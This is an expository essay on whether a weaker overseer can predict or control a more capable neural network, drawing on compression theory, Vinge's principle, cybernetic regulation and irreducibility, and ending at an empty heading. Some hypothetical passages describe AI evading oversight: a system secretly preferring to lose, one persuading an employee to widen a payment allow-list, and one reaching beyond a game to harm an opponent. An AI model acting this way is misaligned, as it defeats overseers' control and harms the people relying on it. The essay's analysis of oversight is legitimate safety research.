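# Can a smaller overseer predict and control a neural network? Prediction limits and the compressibility of learned models

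## What it means to predict, control or compress a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets those numbers from examples. Neural networks answer questions, write software and play board games, in some fields better than any person, but they still need supervision. An overseer is the person, program or model that must predict, judge or correct another system. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the overseen system and its overseer on a given task.

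One argument holds that an overseer much less capable than a system cannot reliably predict it, and so cannot control it. Whether the overseer can predict a neural network depends a good deal on whether the network can be compressed, meaning that it has a description that is much shorter than the network itself or takes much less computation to use. The step from failed prediction to failed control depends on what exactly the overseer has to predict.

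### Weights, training and a single run

A network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons, which are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance. The numbers that training sets are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. A language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. In post-training, its developers refine it with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and each use of the model is called a run, or inference.

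To run a language model, software cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who has the weights can repeat and inspect each of these steps.

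Calculating a large neural network's output by hand would take too long because there are so many steps. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used to process each token (a word or part of a word), according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026). At roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, processing one token takes about 100 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second would need about three thousand years.

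Full access to a network's weights is therefore not the same as understanding the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at those weights. They tie understanding to compactness because people can vary a compact description and apply it to new problems.

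Reading the network one neuron at a time does not solve this problem, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. The paper reviews mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out. Researchers in this field aim for a specification about as explicit as the outline of a program.

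### Three senses of "smaller"

An overseer can be smaller than the system it oversees by having fewer parameters, less computation to use, or less skill. These often go together, but not always. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek V4 models, has 284 billion parameters, yet in the company's internal tests its base version beat the base version of the older V3.2, which has 671 billion, on most benchmarks. More computation can also make up for having fewer parameters on some tasks. Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it can use more tokens to think, but it still does worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require a long series of actions.

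How well an overseer can predict a system depends partly on whether it lacks computation, skill or access to the weights. An overseer with the weights and as much computation as the system can predict its output exactly, even with no skill, by running a copy on the same input with the same random choices. This helps little if the overseer cannot tell whether the output is good, and not at all if it has only a hundredth of the computation. A skilled reviewer without access to the weights may judge the output very well and still be unable to predict the next one.

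For skill there is a convenient scale, the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Differences between two ratings translate into expected scores, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the scale to contests between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it. If the overseer has rating $E_O$ and the system rating $E_S$, the overseer's expected score is

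$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_S - E_O)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09, and a player rated 800 points below has one of 1/101, or about 0.01. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions, and a rating is meaningful only relative to other players in the same pool.

Engels and colleagues also separate general skill from skill at a particular task. In their model, general skill has no effect on task performance below a certain threshold, improves it above that threshold, and stops improving it once performance reaches its maximum. One of their test cases is a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can open with 1 and then answer every addition of *k* with 5 − *k*, which leads through 6, 11 and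 16 to 21. A weak player who knows this rule and moves first beats any opponent. A sufficiently short account of a task can thus eliminate the capability gap on that task, though few tasks of interest have such an account.

### Four targets of prediction

Suppose a company lets an AI system pay its invoices. An overseer might try to predict the system's exact output, including which invoice it will pay next and what it will write to the supplier. The overseer might instead estimate a statistic over many inputs, such as the share of invoices that the system pays twice. It might establish a property, such as that the system never sends money to an account outside an approved list. Or it might predict only the outcome, such as that every supplier will have the right amount at the end of the month. Exact prediction means naming the output or action on a given input. The other three are forms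 of coarse prediction, which does not specify the individual output.

Controlling a system means keeping its behaviour within acceptable limits by altering the system, blocking its actions or stopping it in time. Few settings require exact prediction. The clearest case that does is a system whose actions take effect immediately and cannot be reversed, because the overseer must decide whether to let it act on a particular input before seeing the output. If the overseer can review each output before it takes effect, such as a payment before it reaches the bank, it can judge the output directly.

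Statistics are enough when errors are small and reversible. They can also be enough when errors are grave, provided the rate is low enough. Engels and colleagues cite US safety standards that require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours, and less than one instance of core damage per 10,000 years in a nuclear reactor. Such rates are hard to verify. To be 95% confident, from testing alone, that a system fails in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. This also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in use and that the system does not behave differently when tested. Rare events, meaning behaviour so infrequent that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it, are therefore a separate problem.

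A low average error rate does not protect against an attacker who searches for exceptions. If one invoice in a billion triggers a fraudulent payment, an attacker who finds it will submit it repeatedly. The overseer therefore needs the rule to hold for every input, but it does not always have to establish this by analyzing the network. Payment software can enforce the rule by rejecting every account outside the approved list, whatever the network does. This works only for limits that a programmer can write down.

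In delegated work, the outcome is often what matters. A novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing a single move. Engels and colleagues likewise judge their contests only by whether the overseer stops the evading system, not by whether it anticipated the individual steps. The overseer then has less to predict, but it must be able to tell a good result from one that merely looks good, and it needs some assurance that the system did no damage on the way.

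### Short descriptions and cheap ones

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, a plain list of V4-Pro's parameters would take up 3.2 terabytes. A lossless description lets the reader reconstruct the original completely, as a ZIP file does. A lossy description discards some of it, as a compressed photograph does. A lossy description of a network may reproduce its behaviour but not its weights, or only some aspect of its behaviour. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but a lossy description, its temperature and pressure, is enough to predict and control the gas accurately. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this works for brains, and by extension for networks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique.

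The limit of lossless compression is an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print, and with the digits of π, which look random but come from a short program. The choice of programming language changes the length by no more than a constant. Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs. Fewer than $2^{m}$ programs are shorter than *m* bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

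Whether an object has a short description depends on what one wants to predict about it. Take a function with 64 inputs, each either on or off, and one output. A complete table of the function has $2^{64}$ rows, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If the output is on exactly when more than half the inputs are on, that one rule replaces the table without any loss and is easy to apply. If someone instead sets the output in each row by tossing a coin, almost certainly no rule that reproduces the output column is appreciably shorter than the column itself, which would occupy 2.3 million terabytes. It is still easy to predict that half of the random table's rows are on, to within a few parts in ten billion.

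A trained network lies somewhere between these extremes. The 3.2 terabytes of V4-Pro are about 700,000 times smaller than the random column, so the network is already a compressed description of its own behaviour. The dispute is about how much further it can be compressed. This is difficult to settle by trying to compress it, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Practical compressors give upper bounds, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, but no general way of knowing how close a bound is to the true value. A short description may therefore exist even if nobody has found one. For example, if a cipher with a secret 128-bit key had filled in the table, the cipher and the key would be a very short description of it, but the column would look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

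A short description of a network may take extremely long to run. AlphaZero, a network that mastered board games by playing against itself, used no training data. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, notes that a random seed and a short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm are in principle enough to specify it. But anyone who wants to use that program to predict AlphaZero's next move must first repeat the entire training. The related theoretical measure is logical depth, which *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines, roughly, as the time needed to generate a string from its shortest description. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a sequence of strings for which the running time of the shortest program grows faster than any computable function.

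Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is a poor guide to what a limited overseer can use. One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a set number of steps. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further and proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data, separate from what looks random to that observer. For AlphaZero, the researcher at ARC suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the last and quicker to run. An overseer could then choose one that fits its limits, since a human reader needs a short description and a small program needs one that is quick to run.

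Some sceptics argue that a weaker overseer cannot predict a stronger system, because foreseeing its every choice would take equal skill. This idea is known as Vinge's principle. Others argue that a capable network has no short explanation, because it has absorbed a complicated world and because some of its computations may be irreducible, meaning that no method can get the result with less work than running them. Interpretability researchers reply that a network can have an explanation that is faithful to its computations and short enough to check. ARC seeks to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, including the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never appeared in testing, using explanations that people need not be able to read. Proponents of scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, argue that an overseer needs to check a system's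 work rather than predict it, and can use aids such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

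## The case that a weaker overseer cannot predict a stronger system

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write about characters much more intelligent than himself. When he tried, the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either. An author can look up the facts that a brilliant character would know, but cannot give that character a plan too clever for the author to think of.

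The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a weaker overseer cannot predict a stronger system, using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they gave up the ability to predict its moves when they wrote it. The version of the argument on Arbital covers only predictions people make without a machine's help.

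### Solved games and rich domains

The restriction to complicated domains is necessary. Players can fill the nine squares of tic-tac-toe in at most 362,880 different orders, and most adults can learn to play it perfectly. They can then always get a draw, even against a more intelligent opponent, because the opponent has no better move to find. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to search them all. Most practical tasks are more complicated still, because they involve other people, other machines and facts that no set of rules covers.

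Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines a system as cognitively uncontainable for a person who cannot think of all the strategies it might use. The classic cause is superior skill. Unpredictability alone does not prove superior skill, however, because a program that is less competent than a person overall can still surprise that person by searching possibilities that people find hard to explore.

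In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics needed to see why it would work. An overseer who reviews a system's plans before they take effect may be equally unable to understand them, so the problem is not limited to prediction.

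Even in a solved game, a player is safe only while the opposing system is confined to the game. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe machine uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The opponent's complete knowledge of tic-tac-toe did not cover everything the machine could do.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of the principle for superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof works by contradiction:

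1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. The supposition is therefore false, and nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy supposes a person who predicts every decision correctly. If that supposition is false, the person must get some decision wrong, but perhaps only one in a hundred. He accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and claims only that its accuracy has a limit. Someone who guesses each of Deep Blue's moves with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, has only about a 1.5% chance of guessing 40 in a row. Such a person could predict Deep Blue very well and still lose to it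 regularly, because a single bad move can decide a game.

Being able to predict a system's decisions implies being able to make them only if the predictions also arrive in time and come from the overseer's own abilities. An overseer who reads the system's written plan can often predict what it will do next, but can copy its decisions only while the system keeps supplying plans.

The largest gap in the proof is the step from making the same decisions to being as smart. An overseer with no skill can predict each of a network's outputs by running a copy of it. If running the copy makes the overseer as smart as the network, then the network is not smarter than every person, and the definition does not apply to it. If it does not, the third line of the proof is false. A reader commenting below the Arbital entry raises the same difficulty, arguing that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's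 calculations by hand and would then be slower than Deep Blue, but not less competent.

Calculating a large model's output by hand is impractical because a single token can take a person thousands of years. A copy run on a computer is faster, but it needs the same inputs as the original. If a system is negotiating with a supplier, nobody can run the copy ahead of the negotiation without knowing what the supplier will reply. Copying therefore works well for a system that answers a single known question, but much less well for one that acts over weeks in a changing environment.

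Equal skill does not guarantee exact prediction. Two chess players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, because several moves are about equally good. Neither skill nor exact prediction guarantees the other, but the proof treats them as equivalent.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though safer AI remains worth working for. The proof does not establish that impossibility, because payment software with an approved list can guarantee limits on a system's payments without predicting any of them. His later paper, *On monitorability of AI* (2024), argues that advanced systems will have some capabilities that nobody, not even an AI monitor, can reliably predict before they appear. This would be a more serious problem for coarse prediction, although he grants that general trends, and possibly some specific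 capabilities, are predictable. He cites the complexity of the systems, the limits of human understanding and the emergence of behaviour from interacting parts. These are reasons to expect surprises, but they do not prove that predicting such capabilities is impossible.

### Whether alignment requires prediction

Some proponents restate the argument in terms of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The system's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The value of a situation *s* under that policy is the total reward the system can expect from there on:

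$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\ A_t \sim \pi(s)\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the action the policy picks, $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, $S_{t+1}$ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest value. To work out these expectations, a system that plans needs a model of its environment, a representation of what follows from each action. On this view, more intelligent systems have better models, because acting well in many circumstances depends on anticipating the results. To predict the system's actions, an overseer must reproduce its policy, and therefore the values and the model behind it. A less intelligent overseer cannot do this because its model is worse.

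This version improves on Yampolskiy's proof because it needs no definition of superintelligence and implies that prediction gets steadily harder as the capability gap widens. Its proponents also argue that the overseer is unlikely to find a shortcut, because training pushes a system to be accurate, simple and fast all at once, which leaves a highly intelligent system with few inefficiencies for a weaker predictor to exploit. The argument therefore depends on how far a trained network can be compressed, which is an empirical question.

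The overseer also needs a model of the system, which probably does not require modelling the environment as well as the system does. A club chess player who has studied a champion's games may know which opening she will choose without understanding the position as well as she does. In many situations, a better model of the environment does not change the best action. For example, an ordinary driver can predict that a racing driver will stop at a red light. Prediction fails when the best action under the system's model differs from the best action under the overseer's, which may be rare in routine work and common in the cases that matter most.

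An overseer could try to predict the system's goals instead of its actions. The same proponents think this also gets harder as the system becomes more capable, because its estimate of what is valuable depends on its model of what will happen. They think the prediction must also become more accurate. If training gives a weak system a goal that covers only some of the things people care about, the mismatch may do little harm. A strong system with the same goal will give up the things the goal leaves out to get slightly more of what it includes, and under plausible assumptions the loss can grow without limit. The proponents allow that good approximations may still be possible.

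Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a more general conclusion in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alignment means giving a system goals that agree with those of people. They argue that nobody can tell whether a system is aligned without knowing what kinds of outcomes it will work towards, so solving the alignment problem first requires solving a prediction problem. That problem is to say whether running the system will lead to one of a set of acceptable outcomes, such as all those in which humanity survives. This is coarse prediction, so Vinge's principle, which concerns exact moves, does not show that it is impossible.

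They therefore offer a separate argument, starting from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation in advance. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system's deliberations will lead to unacceptable outcomes, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the procedure to itself and skip the deliberation. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

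The premise is plausible for exact conclusions but much less so for coarse ones. A cook may not know what she will decide to serve tonight, but she can be practically certain that she will not decide to poison her guests. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that they have no argument from first principles for the premise and rely on its intuitive appeal. They also assume that the procedure must be simpler than the system. They grant that an outside observer could in principle predict a person's choice of dinner from detailed knowledge of the brain, using much more computation than the person uses to choose. The argument therefore does not rule out prediction by an overseer that has less skill than the system but far more computation.

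### Harder moves, easier results

Proponents of Vinge's principle also believe that a weaker observer can know a good deal about a stronger system. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win, and the better it played, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. This combination of growing doubt about the moves and growing confidence in the result is called Vingean uncertainty.

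A thought experiment shows that predicting a program's moves is separate from predicting the result of the game. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play might give each a probability of 5%. A second program could draw its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that the observer assigns in each position. The observer's forecast of the next move would be the same for both programs, but the forecast of the result would differ, because the random program will almost certainly lose to any competent opponent. If Deep Blue plays a strange move, the observer suspects that the move has a purpose, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder. The observer's confidence in Deep Blue therefore comes from knowing that it chooses moves to win, and could not come from adding up forecasts of individual moves.

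A beginner who understands neither player's moves can still use Elo ratings to estimate each player's chance of winning. Ignoring draws, the beginner's uncertainty about the winner is 1 bit if the players have equal ratings, 0.44 bits if one is rated 400 points higher, and 0.08 bits if the gap is 800 points.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this reply, using the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example, and argue that it begs the question because it takes the system's goal as given. If a goal is a summary of what a system tends to do, then whoever knows the goal has already predicted the behaviour. If the system acquired its goal in training, the overseer has to find out which goal that was. A robot that learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to value finding the square, or to value red floors. If it values red floors, it might start painting the ground once someone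 gives it red paint. Programmers would know the goal if they could write it directly into the system, but the most capable systems are not built that way.

The objection is sound, and its effect on the Elo figures is large. A player with an 800-point advantage has an expected score of 0.99. If there is a 10% chance that the player secretly wants to lose, which it can easily do, its expected score drops to about 0.89, slightly below that of an honest player with only a 400-point advantage. Making the player stronger cannot raise its expected score above 0.9. Once a system is much more skilled than its opponents, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the outcome comes from uncertainty about the system's goal.

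An overseer can predict some things about a system without knowing its goal. People who found a well-designed alien machine could infer from its pipes and superconducting cables that it moves energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals call for the same means, which is known as instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy counts this convergence among the things people can predict about advanced systems. But such predictions are more useful as warnings than as reassurance, since a system with a harmful goal would also seek energy, money and computers.

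Limits on what is physically possible do not depend on the system's goal either. No matter how intelligent a system is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. These predictions are as reliable as people's knowledge of the domain, which is good for chemistry but poor for, say, how people persuade each other.

### From prediction to control

The argument that an overseer that cannot predict a system also cannot control it has a precedent in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proposed the law of requisite variety, "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinct states or actions. If a system can disturb things in more ways than its overseer can respond, some of the disturbance will get through.

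The summary *Ashby Ch 11* gives the argument in terms of a table with a row for every disturbance and a column for every response. Suppose that the weather would leave a room anywhere from 0 to 7 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, and that a cooler can lower the temperature by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. At any one setting, the eight kinds of weather lead to eight different temperatures. A particular temperature can therefore occur at most once for each setting, or four times in all. To cover eight kinds of weather takes at least 8/4 = 2 temperatures, and the following choice of settings achieves this:

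| Degrees too warm without cooling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Degrees too warm afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With variety measured in bits, as the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

$$V_{\text{outcome}} \geq V_{\text{disturbance}} - V_{\text{response}}$$

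or, in the example, 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Applied to oversight, it implies that someone who can distinguish and answer only a few of a system's possible actions cannot hold the result to a single exact state.

Few overseers need to do that. Suppose the people in the room accept any temperature within four degrees of the target. If the cooler always runs at its highest setting, the room ends up between 3 degrees too cold and 4 degrees too warm, so all eight cases are acceptable with one response and no thermometer. This is consistent with the law, which assumes that different disturbances lead to different results under the same response. That assumption fails here because the only results being distinguished are acceptable and unacceptable, and all eight disturbances lead to an acceptable one. The smallest number of outcomes is also not always the best. Cooling just enough, up to the maximum of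 3 degrees, produces five different temperatures instead of two, but leaves the room on average 1.25 degrees too warm instead of 2.

The web entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a similar objection and gives a bacterium as an example. The bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, but this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a quite complex environment. Some disturbances also die out without any response from a regulator, as when thick walls even out the heat of the day.

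In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) later set out to prove the stronger claim that whatever controls a system successfully must contain a model of it. If they were right, a weak overseer that could not model a strong system could not control it either.

In their theorem, a state *s* of the system and a response *r* of the regulator together determine an outcome *z*. In the thermostat example that *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* treats as the archetype, *s* is the fluctuation in the outside temperature and *r* is what the thermostat does about it. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

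$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and high if many outcomes are about equally likely. Suppose that in some state *s*, an optimal regulator uses responses that lead to two different outcomes. It could shift probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall, which would make the outcome frequencies more unequal and reduce the entropy. But an optimal regulator already keeps entropy as low as possible, so all the responses it uses in state *s* must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore keep one of them and drop the rest, which leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this rule maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

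This result is much weaker than the title implies. Conant and Ashby note in the paper that the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that other optimal regulators need not be models. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. The regulator's rule may even assign the same response to every state, as the cooler does when it always runs at its highest setting. Low entropy also does not guarantee a good result, since the temperature of a room has zero entropy even when a broken heater keeps it at exactly 40 degrees.

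The rule can merge any number of states into one response, so even if every good regulator had to be a model, the theorem would not require the model to be as detailed as the system. For example, payment software that sorts every proposed payment into "allow" or "block" is a model of the payments in this sense, with two values, but it contains no information about the network that proposed them.

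In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title, which they note John Baez and John Wentworth had already pointed out in blog posts. Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which counts an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set, and interpret the list as what the agent believes. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives information, so an observer can describe every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

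However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door but has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs about the suspects change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem gives designers no reason to follow Conant and Ashby's recommendation to begin by building a model. How much an overseer has to know about a system depends on how far its task requires it to update its beliefs as evidence comes in.

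Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to its cause. A centre in a cow's brain produces more heat after the blood has cooled, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and let the cow respond before its blood cools. Regulation that waits for an error always leaves some variation in the result, but regulation that responds to the cause can in principle be perfect. An overseer who cannot foresee what a system will do can only correct errors after they occur, which is tolerable if the errors are small and reversible.

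In all the examples in favour of coarse control, the disturbances do not depend on the regulator. Conant and Ashby assume that the system's states occur with fixed or slowly changing frequencies. The weather, for example, does not change in response to the cooler's settings. A capable system, however, might learn which payments the software blocks and then persuade an employee to add a new account to the approved list. The software would then let money go to the wrong account while still enforcing its rule correctly.

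## The case that a capable network has no short account

Sceptics claim that a capable network has no short description. They make a separate claim that no calculation yields the network's output with less work than running it. If both are true, even an overseer as skilled as the network may be unable to predict it.

Either claim can be true without the other. A table filled in by coin tosses has no short description, but finding the output for a given input takes a single look-up. Some processes follow a rule that fits on one line, yet the only way to reach the millionth step seems to be to work through the 999,999 before it.

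### Knowledge that does not compress

Lillicrap and Kording argue that capable networks have no short description, and begin by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games if play stops as soon as someone wins, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 possibilities each. Writers of instructional books have long tried to reduce good play to rules, mostly without success. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

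The number of games can't explain the difference, because one short rule can replace a table with 2<sup>64</sup> rows. Even perfect play in Go has a short description, which is to follow every possible continuation to the end and choose a move that leads to the best result. That instruction fits into a few lines of code, but no computer could finish carrying it out. Go appears to lack an instruction that is both short and quick to carry out.

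Knowledge of the world is a better example of something with no short description. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others or from a general law. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and Lillicrap and Kording think a person may know megabytes of information about each. At one megabyte per category, about the text of a long novel, that is 30 gigabytes, or a hundredth of the space that V4-Pro's parameters take up. How far real networks compress has to be measured, but even a hundredfold compression of V4-Pro would leave an account as long as 30,000 long novels.

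Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect systems with broad abilities to compress less well than specialised ones. Short models work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, but heavily compressed approximations tend to perform poorly in complicated domains. They allow that someone may find a compact language for describing trained networks, and suggest testing it by whether programmers can use it to write a strong Go network without training one.

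The length of a description also depends on what its reader already knows. In information theory, *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* given *y* as input. If *x* is a network that contains many facts about balloons and *y* is an encyclopedia, *K*(*x*|*y*) may be much smaller than *K*(*x*), because the program can take the facts from the encyclopedia. An overseer who has the same facts only needs to find out how the network uses them and where its version of them is wrong. Incompressible knowledge is a serious obstacle when the overseer lacks it, for example if the network can design a compound that no chemist has ever made.

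### A short recipe for a long list of weights

Lillicrap and Kording propose understanding how a network learns instead of what it has learned. A few equations describe its architecture, the error that training reduces, and the rule for changing the weights. But most of the information in the weights comes from the training data, which nobody can convey in a few equations. Even someone who heard the contents and label of every training image read aloud would not understand the whole collection.

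AlphaZero is an exception to the claim that capable networks have no short description. It had no training data, so the game rules, learning algorithm and random seed together form a short description of it in Kolmogorov's sense.

Even so, an overseer can learn little from the recipe about what the trained network will do. The overseer can see that training rewards wins and infer that the network will probably play to win, but can't tell which openings it will prefer or which positions it will misjudge. To find out, the overseer would have to repeat the training, which would produce a copy of the network. For a language model, the recipe also includes an enormous body of training text, so it is long as well as slow to run.

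With a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity takes this cost into account. In symbols, the definition that ARC gives is

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } x \text{ in at most } t(|x|) \text{ steps}\,\}$$

where |*p*| is the length of the program, |*x*| is the length of the string, and *t* is the limit. With a generous limit, AlphaZero's recipe counts as a description and the value is small. With a limit shorter than the training run, the recipe no longer counts, and the best description anyone knows may be little shorter than the list of weights.

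An overseer also doesn't need to reproduce every weight. Training the same design twice with different random seeds gives two different networks, which may perform equally well. ARC points to a measure called sophistication, which ignores such accidental details. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks like a random member. A string of coin tosses has very high Kolmogorov complexity but very low sophistication, because "it is random" covers everything important about it. AlphaZero's sophistication is also low, because its training recipe, without the seed, specifies the set of networks it can produce. But working out what those networks have in common could again take a great deal of computation, so the main obstacle for AlphaZero's overseer is the amount of computation rather than the length of the description.

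### Processes without a shortcut

The second claim rests on the work of Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, who calls processes without a shortcut computationally irreducible. His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight digits as a binary number.

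Rule 128 is reducible. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A cell will therefore be 1 after a million steps exactly when every cell within a million places of it was 1 at the start. Checking this means reading about two million cells instead of carrying out about a trillion updates. Nobody has such a shortcut for rule 110, whose table is the same size. With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every program. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules with complicated behaviour are irreducible.

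In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram extends this idea to trained systems. In one experiment, he used a grid in which each position follows either rule 4 or rule 146, and searched for an arrangement of rules that produces a pattern lasting exactly 50 steps. The program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. The search succeeded easily, but most of the solutions had no recognisable mechanism. Placing rule 146 at a single well-chosen position also works, but the search does not normally find this simple solution. A task can therefore have a short solution even when the system that learned it uses a complicated one.

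Wolfram concludes that nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, although there will be limited pockets of reducibility. His experiments support this only weakly. The systems are tiny, and they were trained by random changes rather than the gradient-based methods that developers use for large networks. He also infers irreducibility from how the patterns look, but failing to see a mechanism in a picture does not show that there is none.

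Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter essay, quotes Wolfram's further conclusion that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from irreducible processes and probably from much of its success. On this view, developers must trade interpretability against power. The essay still predicts that engineers will make neural networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but never perfectly so.

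Even if a language model were computationally irreducible, an overseer with the weights and enough computing power could still predict a single run by running a copy.

### Coarse predictions of irreducible automata

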